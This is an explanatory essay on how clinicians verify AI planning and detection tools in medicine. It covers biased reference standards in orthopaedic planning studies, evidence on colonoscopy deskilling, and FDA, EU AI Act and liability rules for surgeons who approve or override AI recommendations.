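Orthopaedic AI research uses several kinds of reference standard, including experts' measurements, the plan used in surgery, scans taken afterwards and patients' outcomes (Gherghe, Grigore and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Implant Positioning, Dislocation Risk Prediction, and Surgical Indications*). Planning studies often use the approved plan or the implanted size. Either standard is circular if the surgeon chose the plan or size after seeing the proposal being tested.

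For example, suppose the software's default plans have the right implant size for 70 out of 100 knees. If the surgeon corrects all 30 errors, researchers who compare the defaults with her approved plans will find that the software was 70% accurate. If she checks less carefully and corrects only 15, it will seem 85% accurate, and if she approves every default unchanged, it will seem 100% accurate.

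In the study by Lambrechts and colleagues, this bias should have favoured the default plans, because the surgeons had started from them, but the AI plans still did better. However, the standard also favoured the AI, because the models were trained to imitate the surgeons who set it. An AI plan that repeated a surgeon's mistake would count as correct. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that surgeons don't agree on what a correct knee plan is.

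The robotic knee study is circular in a different way. Hu and colleagues included the target gaps in the model's input, then scored its plans by how close they came to those targets. The results show that the model can usually produce a plan that meets a target, but not that 18 millimetres was the best gap for a particular patient.

The implanted size is a more independent standard than the approved plan, because the surgeon has new information when she chooses it. A cup that is much too large won't fit in the socket, even if it was in the plan. But when two neighbouring sizes would both fit, she may well use the planned one because it was in the plan.

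This affects the evidence that AI plans hip replacements better than X-ray templates do. *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning* (Altahtamouni, Salman and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight Chinese studies. The odds of matching the implanted size exactly were 3.85 times as high with AI for the cup (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 5.32) and 3.28 times as high for the stem (2.56 to 4.22). The review doesn't report which plans the surgeons had seen before they chose the implants, and how this affects the results depends on each study's design.

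Four of the studies, by Anwar, Ding, Huo, Xie and their colleagues, planned each hip with both AI and a template and compared both plans with the implant the patient received. If the surgeon had worked from one of these plans, the implanted size would be biased towards it, making that plan look more accurate relative to the other. The comparison is fair only if the surgeon had seen neither plan or had given both equal weight.

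The surgeon in Huo's study had not seen the plans, so its results can be used to check the other studies. The cup results give an odds ratio of about 4.3 in favour of the AI plans. This is close to the pooled figure, but the study included so few hips that the true value could plausibly be between about 2 and 9.

The other four studies, one by Chen's team, two by Wu's and one by Yang's, used AI plans for some patients and templates for others. If surgeons worked from the plan made for each patient, their tendency to follow it would have benefited both methods. This tendency would give AI an unfair advantage only if surgeons followed a 3D plan more closely than a template, which they might do because a 3D plan looks more precise and covers more of the operation. One group of patients could also have been easier to plan for than the other.

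The advantage over templates is probably real, since it also appears when the surgeon hasn't seen the plans. The AI plans' absolute accuracy is much less certain. Exact matches for the cup ranged from 54% in one of Wu's studies to 84% in Xie's. Wu's surgeons presumably saw the AI plan and still chose a different cup for nearly half their patients. The 84% is harder to interpret without knowing whether Xie's surgeons saw the plans, because following them closely would produce a high match rate even if another size would have been better.

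## Clinical records: how clinicians perform without the tool afterwards

A log of a surgeon's edits shows how she responded to the software, but not whether she could still have planned the operation herself. Clinicians need some of that ability to verify a tool's recommendations, because a correction counts towards *d* in the accuracy formula only if they reach the right answer. A tool that works out the answers for them also gives them less practice at doing it themselves.

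Clinicians' performance without the tool is most directly linked to how well they catch its omission errors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, and detection software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. When the software misses a polyp, no box appears and the doctor has to find it by eye. How many polyps doctors find with the software switched off is therefore a fair measure of their ability to catch its misses. It may overestimate that ability, because doctors who know the software is off aren't waiting for a box.

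Endoscopy centres already record the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. If using an AI tool erodes doctors' skill at finding adenomas, the rate in colonoscopies done without the tool should fall after centres introduce it.

### Four centres in Poland

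Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found such a fall. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the "off" days of the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after its arrival, while doctors got used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

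| Unaided examinations that found an adenoma | Before the tool | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| Centre 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| Centre 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

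The overall drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But in a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the tool.

The later group of patients was slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and included more men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89), almost the same as the 0.70 before adjustment. However, the reason for the examination was missing from more than a third of the records, so the adjustment could have missed a real difference in risk.

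Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the tool on. Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors may have paid less attention to each one. Patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas. The size of the increase is uncertain, though, because each centre contributed between 197 and 201 examinations to the earlier group, which looks like a quota. If the researchers stopped at about 200, workload grew by less than the totals suggest.

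Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could explain why rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. It doesn't easily explain why the average across all four centres fell, unless the centres joined the study when their rates were unusually high.

The examinations with the tool on give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such software raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, doctors in Poland should have found adenomas in about 36% of the examinations with the tool. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than before the tool was introduced. Busier clinics or lower-risk patients would lower the rate both with and without the tool.

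Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated the software's benefit, because doctors in them also alternated between aided and unaided examinations and may have become worse at the unaided ones. That could be part of the answer, but Sánchez describes two trials in which the software raised detection by about 9 and 14 points, so some benefit would remain even if detection in the unaided group had fallen by six points.

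### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if the tool did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that natural changes over time are an unlikely explanation, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They may just have searched less carefully after getting used to the tool's boxes. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop points to "a genuine change in behavior".

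An eye-tracking experiment they cite fits this explanation, since doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was running. But the Polish records didn't include how long doctors spent looking, so the study can't show whether they rushed. The cause matters because a doctor who has become less watchful might recover as soon as she notices it, while one who has lost the skill needs practice.

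The missed growths also seem to have been mostly the less dangerous ones. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination both before and after. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study was too small to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

### Taking the tool away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the tool is removed altogether. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the tool, then with it, and then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

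| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 with over 1,000 and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| The tool during the "after" period | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| A successful examination | Found an adenoma or cancer | Found a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Success rate before and after | 28.4%, 22.4% | 29.7%, 30.0% |
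| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of success after the tool with the odds before, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Both ratios in the table adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients.

The Norwegian interval excludes a drop as large as the Polish one. The bottom of the interval corresponds to a fall in the success rate from 29.7% to about 25.7%, whereas the Polish odds ratio would have lowered it to below 23%. The interval for the experienced doctors alone also excludes a drop that large (0.93, from 0.76 to 1.12). But the Polish interval is also wide, and a true drop of two to four points in Norway would be compatible with both studies.

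Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Pedersen and colleagues ignored polyps under 5 mm, and doctors estimated the size by eye. In one trial that Sánchez describes, much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors who are used to the tool mainly miss very small polyps, the Polish measure would show it and the Norwegian one would not. That would be less dangerous for patients than a general decline, since small polyps are less likely to become cancer.

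The timing also differs. In Poland, a doctor might use the tool on Monday and work without it on Tuesday. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger during the period when doctors use the tool and fade after it is removed. The Polish arrangement is more relevant for judging a verifier, because she has to catch the tool's errors while she is using it every day, and it would be too late if her vigilance recovered only after the hospital removed it.

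Norway's experienced doctors don't seem to have benefited from the tool, so they may also have had little to lose when it was removed. Their success rate was 28.3% before the tool and 26.7% with it. Some may have largely ignored the boxes, in which case their results can't show whether relying on the tool does harm.

The seven less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. The doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did most of the later examinations, so the overall rise from 31.9% to 36.3% doesn't show that the group learned from the tool. After adjusting for this, the odds ratio comparing the period after the tool with the period before it was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Length of participation had no significant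 effect on detection rates, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, particularly as three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

### Three years in Japan

A Japanese study weakens the case that alternating between aided and unaided work caused the Polish drop. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre that had installed the tool in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, matching patients examined with the tool to similar patients examined without it. Detection in the unaided examinations did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived kept improving without it, and the others showed no significant change.

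*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Three years is also long enough for ordinary learning to have offset a small loss. The editorial says that the Polish drop was greatest among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study had no inexperienced doctors.

A better test would introduce the tool at different centres in random order, then compare unaided examinations at centres with and without it during the same months. A busy winter or a change in screening policy would then affect both groups. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take about 800 unaided examinations in each group, plus somewhat more to allow for differences between doctors and centres. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence that these tools reduce unaided detection is weak, at least for doctors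 who have already learned the skill. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and his co-authors call it hypothesis-generating.

### Surgeons who start with the software

None of these studies included complete beginners. The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined, and the Japanese study excluded novices. Someone who learns with the tool from the first day may never acquire the unaided skill, and a before-and-after study can't detect this because it only measures whether doctors lose skill they already had.

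In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) imagine a resident planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. In traditional training, the resident reads the scan, works out a plan and defends it to a senior surgeon. They worry that if software classifies the fracture and proposes a way to fix the bone, the resident may become good at verifying plans without learning to make one.

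Their article is an editorial with no data of its own, and its claims rest on different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Residents may learn to verify plans without learning to make them | Argued from theories of how people become experts |
| Surgeons will get less planning experience if AI proposes the approach | Argued |
| Over-reliance worries surgeons and trainees | Measured, in a survey of opinions |
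| Wrong AI prompts reverse correct diagnoses | Measured in radiology and pathology |
| Unaided detection falls after a period of AI use | Measured in colonoscopy, with conflicting results |
| Regular assessments without AI will protect trainees' judgement | Proposed |

Vaishya and Vaish describe detection in colonoscopy falling when doctors "returned to unaided practice", but the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days. Detection did not measurably fall among the Norwegian doctors, who had stopped using the tool.

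The argument about residents is still plausible. Expertise in planning probably comes from choosing an implant, having a senior surgeon object, and finding out in the operating room who was right. A resident who begins with a finished draft doesn't choose the implant first and may learn less from the surgeon's objection. But software could also give residents far more cases and immediate feedback, and Vaishya and Vaish accept that AI can help people learn when it does this.

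The planning experiments don't show how clinicians perform without the tool afterwards. OrthoPilot raised the scores of junior physicians' plans, but those scores measure what they could do with the tool. Chen's lung-surgery experiment left a gap between its two rounds of planning, which helps to keep one round from influencing the other, whereas a study of learning would look for that influence. Such a study could randomly assign residents planning hip operations either to start from a software draft or to commit to their own plan first. After a year, both groups would plan new cases unaided and review drafts with planted faults. The review task matters more here, because residents who had become slow at drawing plans might still be good at catching bad ones.

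Vaishya and Vaish recommend a similar clinician-first order for everyday teaching, in which the trainee reasons independently, then sees the AI's recommendation and explains what it added and where it might be wrong. This takes longer than approving a draft, so a department that bought the software to save time will be tempted to skip it.

### The surgeons who never learned to open the abdomen

Some skills can disappear without harming anyone. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the US, recalls worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole (laparoscopic) and robotic surgery would fix a complication, because "they don't know how to open the abdomen." He says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because improved technology lets surgeons handle many of those complications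 without open surgery.

Chehade gives no figures and says "many" complications, not all, but the general point is reasonable. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a similar point in Rosenbluth's article when he asks whether the loss of skill from AI matters at all. Few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, as their predecessors did in the 18th century.

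Recommendation tools differ from keyhole surgery because the skill doctors risk losing may be the one they need to notice the tool's mistakes. Surgeons opened the abdomen as a fallback when a keyhole operation went wrong, but they didn't need that skill to notice the problem, because they could see the bleeding on the screen. A doctor who can no longer spot a flat, pale polyp won't know that the software has missed it, and so won't know that she needs a fallback.

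A skill is therefore safer to lose if clinicians can catch the tool's errors without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors who use detection software may shift their attention from scanning every frame to making sure the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. This could be a good trade, at least in part, since the software can't mark a polyp that never appears on screen, but it depends on the software recognising the polyps that do appear. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter on the Polish study, worry about serrated polyps, a type that the study mostly left out of its count and that AI seems to have helped less with.

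Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work or simulation without the AI and audit performance with and without it separately. The audit would also show whether the benefits of this practice outweighed its drawbacks. On days without the AI, some patients may get a less thorough examination so that their doctor can maintain their skills, which is a good reason to do much of the practice on recordings.

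Losing a skill does less harm the more accurate the tool is, as long as the tool stays accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surgeon used to correct 20% of wrong plans and now corrects none. If the software is right in 98% of cases, losing this skill adds four wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. If accuracy falls to 90%, it adds 20. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, tells Rosenbluth that AI differs from older technology because developers train an algorithm at one moment, the world around it changes, and people have to keep checking that it still works. Surgeons who have lost the skill are also less likely to notice when the software becomes less accurate.

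In hip planning, some skills pass this test easily. A surgeon who can no longer trace a pelvis by hand in half an hour can still see when the software's outline cuts through the bone. Even if she has forgotten how to level the pelvis, she can check a leg-length measurement by marking two points herself, as long as the software shows her that it leveled the pelvis correctly. Implant choice is harder to check. A surgeon who has never chosen an implant unaided would notice a cup sticking out of the socket, but she would have little basis for recognizing that a cup that looked fine was a size too large.

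## Rules and liability: what the verifying clinician answers for

A surgeon has to approve the software's plan even if she can't tell that a plausible-looking implant cup is a size too large. Regulators, professional societies and courts all treat her approval as a safeguard, but their rules mostly cover whether she is able to check the software and who is responsible if she doesn't. They rarely require evidence that she catches its mistakes.

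### What the FDA means by independent review

In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which of these programs the Food and Drug Administration regulates as medical devices. The guidance isn't binding, but it sets out how the agency reads a law that exempts software meeting four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as CT scans or heart tracings.
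- It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Failing a condition doesn't keep a program off the market. It puts the program under device regulation, which can include review before sale.

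The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. In one example from the guidance, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program still fails the condition because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the training cases resembled her own patients, or what drove the recommendation.

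The FDA's other examples show how small a difference can decide whether it regulates a program.

| The FDA leaves alone software that... | The FDA regulates software that... |
|---|---|
| drafts a summary and diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | produces the findings by analysing the image |
| predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
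| recommends either conservative care or a spine surgeon for chronic back pain | recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient fits the guidelines | ranks treatments for depression without identifying the studies that best match the patient |

Except for the kidney program, each program on the left can give a single recommendation, which the FDA would normally treat as a directive. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. But the clinician is supposed to check, among other things, whether another option would also be appropriate.

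Hip-planning software is regulated as a medical device because it analyses scans. The FDA's list of regulated software includes programs that build 3D models for planning orthopaedic operations. These programs would still be devices even if they met the independent-review condition by letting the surgeon check every landmark.

For software that does depend on this condition, the FDA asks what the developer has made it possible for clinicians to do. In its examples, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. In the guidance, the FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it doesn't ask how often clinicians catch wrong recommendations or whether they open the explanation at all.

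The FDA recognises automation bias, including commission and omission errors. It reasons that urgency worsens the bias, so it doesn't exempt software for time-critical decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. A larger problem is that enough time doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with only one task.

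The FDA accepts a ranked list of options as support for the clinician's judgement, but this format does not guarantee that clinicians will catch errors. In the radiology experiment with language models, physicians adopted a wrong first choice far more often when it headed a list.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*. AI-based medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale.

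According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the article requires that the person overseeing the system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it when necessary, and stop the system. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. It also objects that the Act puts this duty on the provider, the company that supplies the system, although the setting in which people use the system can also cause automation bias. The provider could put a warning in its training material, but the hospital decides how many plans a surgeon has to review in an hour.

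Hospitals also have duties. Article 26(2) requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could document training with a certificate, but that would be weak evidence of good checking, since wrong advice still misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial after a 20-hour course.

The Act is stricter about identifying people by their biometric data, such as their faces. Generally, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. Article 14 doesn't require a second person, or a separate judgement, for a surgical plan. Two people can share a bias, but an inspector could at least look for evidence that both had checked the identification.

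The duties don't apply to AI in medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for medical devices to 2 August 2028.

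Some planning software may never have to comply. The duties will apply to systems already on the market when they start only if the systems' design later changes substantially. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation doesn't explain what "substantial" means. A hospital could therefore use an older planning program for years without its maker having to meet Article 14.

The requirements could also change before 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a mechanism, agreed in May, to limit the Act's requirements where medical-device law already has similar ones. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed going further and making device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

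### How surgeons' own guidance divides responsibility

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) explains who might be liable when AI contributes to an injury. It is a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). The last column applies its division of liability to hip planning.

| | Could be liable for | Hypothetical example |
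|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defective design, poor testing, or failure to warn of known limits | Not telling surgeons that the software does badly on hips with dysplasia |
| Hospital | Adopting unsuitable software, or failing to monitor, update or withdraw it | Using the software for dysplasia without finding out whether it works there |
| Surgeon | Following advice that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong | Approving a cup that visibly sticks out of the socket |

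According to the white paper, automation bias can lead surgeons to defer to a system, "passively accepting an incorrect recommendation" and in effect giving up their own judgement. The paper describes this as particularly dangerous when the recommendation is plausible. A surgeon who "blindly" follows bad advice can be negligent, and courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. Judges in such cases have said that physicians must independently verify critical information.

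Hashimoto and colleagues also acknowledge that surgeons can't fully examine the reasoning of many AI models. Surgeons can still meet their duty to verify to some extent, because they can measure a hip socket without knowing how the software measured it. But if they can verify a recommendation only by working out the whole plan again, they lose the time that the software saved.

The white paper proposes that hospitals audit the software regularly and that surgeons train for certification on specific tools, learning where each one fails and when to override it. Certification would show that a surgeon had learned about the tool's weaknesses, but not necessarily that she notices them in her twentieth plan of the week. Tests with planted faults would be better evidence, and records of her edits could help if someone judged whether the edits were right.

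Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that surgeons discuss safeguards when they ask patients for consent, including their own role in cross-checking and overriding the AI. Patients will probably find this reassuring. To be fully candid, a surgeon would also need to say how often such checks catch errors, but her hospital is unlikely to have measured this.

### Two plans that end in harm

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of skill and care expected of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty, and that this caused the injury. Hashimoto and colleagues say that legal precedent on AI is scarce, and the rules vary between countries. The two cases below therefore show how courts might reason rather than what they have decided.

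Suppose the software misplaces a landmark on a dysplastic hip and proposes a cup that is too large. The surgeon approves the plan after a few seconds and implants that cup, and the socket cracks.

If the proposed cup visibly overlapped the edge of the bone on screen, a competent surgeon would have seen the problem, so the surgeon was probably negligent. The software's recommendation would be a poor defence. If the landmark was only a few millimetres out and the plan looked normal, the patient has a harder case. Her lawyer might prove from the log that the surgeon barely looked, but would also have to show that a proper check would have prevented the injury. If a careful surgeon would have approved the same plan, the poor check didn't cause the harm.

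The two sides would probably argue about what a careful surgeon would have noticed. An expert witness who already knows the plan was wrong will find the error more easily than a surgeon who expects it to be right. The defence could also cite the mammogram experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The patient's lawyer could reply that the legal standard is what surgeons ought to do, and that a common lapse can still be negligent.

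In the second case, the software proposes the correct cup size, but the surgeon chooses a smaller cup, which later works loose. The log contains both the software's correct recommendation and her choice.

Basile, Bolcato and colleagues (2026), in *When Intuition Meets the Algorithm*, consider this problem in European orthopaedics. They found no relevant court decisions, so their view is a forecast. They expect surgeons may have to justify departing from an AI recommendation even if they don't fully understand how the software reached it. Surgeons would need stronger reasons for departing as the systems become better validated.

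The surgeon's defence would be stronger if they had noted that the bone was weaker than it looked on the scan. Evidence that competent surgeons might choose either size would also help, and the Dutch knee surgeons often disagreed even with their own earlier choices. The patient would also have to show that the larger cup would probably have stayed in place, which is hard because nobody can observe what would have happened with it.

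A surgeon who overrides the AI's plan leaves a record of the disagreement and may be asked to explain it, whereas approving the plan records only a click. A surgeon who worries about lawsuits might therefore approve plans she doubts. The court cases in the white paper show that this wouldn't reliably protect her, since doctors have also been held liable for following bad advice.

Discouraging surgeons from overriding an AI tool could help or harm patients, because a surgeon's changes can improve a weaker tool's answers but worsen those of a very accurate one. A court can learn little from a single injured patient about which situation the surgeon was in.

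### Whether jurors blame doctors for disagreeing with AI

Researchers can test how people assign blame by describing the same injury to mock jurors and varying what the AI recommended and what the doctor did. Hashimoto and colleagues cite one survey of the general public that used scenarios involving clinical AI. It suggested that clinicians who reject an AI's recommendation to depart from standard care do not reduce their risk of being held liable if the patient does badly. This is surprising because keeping to standard care is normally a good defence.

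We can't infer much from the finding about the surgeon who rejected the right cup, since both sizes could be within standard practice. Survey respondents also don't hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions or have to agree on a verdict with other jurors. Any of these might change how much they blame a doctor for disagreeing with a computer.

A more useful experiment would give groups of mock jurors different versions of the hip case, in which the surgeon accepts the wrong plan or overrides the right one, with or without a recorded reason. Some groups would read that an engineer, rather than an AI, had prepared the plan. If they blamed the surgeon for overriding it just as much as the other groups did, the jurors would be reacting to the rejection of the plan, regardless of its source.

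### Blame and control

Some critics of human oversight argue that a nominal check mainly provides someone to blame. It seems unfair to hold a person fully responsible for an error she had little chance of noticing or preventing. Leivaditis and colleagues describe clinicians who may have to endorse advice from software that others designed, without being able to fully examine its reasoning or confirm that the advice suits the patient. The developer decided what the screen shows, and the hospital bought the software and set the schedule, but the surgeon approved the plan.

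Surgeons may also have little say in those earlier decisions. Congdon's *AI in the OR* (2026) quotes a *JAMA* article that calls surgeons' involvement in governing AI tools "scattered", while developers and hospital administrators are constantly present. Hashimoto and colleagues add that companies can use contracts with hospitals to disclaim liability or shift its costs. If surgeons and hospitals pay for the software's errors, its developer has less reason to make those errors easy to catch.

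The case for a named responsible clinician is that a patient needs one person who answers for her care as a whole. The developer may know how the software performs across thousands of hips, but the surgeon has examined this patient and can reject the plan, measure the socket again or choose another cup during the operation. If several people share responsibility, each may assume someone else has checked. Surgeons seem largely to accept the role, since qualitative studies cited in the white paper found they still see themselves as the "captain of the ship".

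The experiment by Liu and Wu gives this argument little support, because telling physicians they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy. The well-timed reminders did help, but only developers and hospitals, not individual physicians, can build them into the software.

Leivaditis and colleagues distinguish duties that a professional can't delegate from responsibilities that belong to the wider system, and they warn against making surgeons solely answerable for failures of design, deployment or regulation. But they also think that repeatedly ignoring a well-validated system without a defensible reason can be as irresponsible as following it uncritically.

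For the hip plan, this would make the surgeon answerable for approving a cup that plainly didn't fit, and the developer for hiding the software's weakness with dysplasia. The hospital would be responsible for giving surgeons enough time to check plans and for finding out whether their checks work. If it had never tested its surgeons with faulty plans, it would struggle to argue in court that it had reasonably relied on the surgeon to catch this one.
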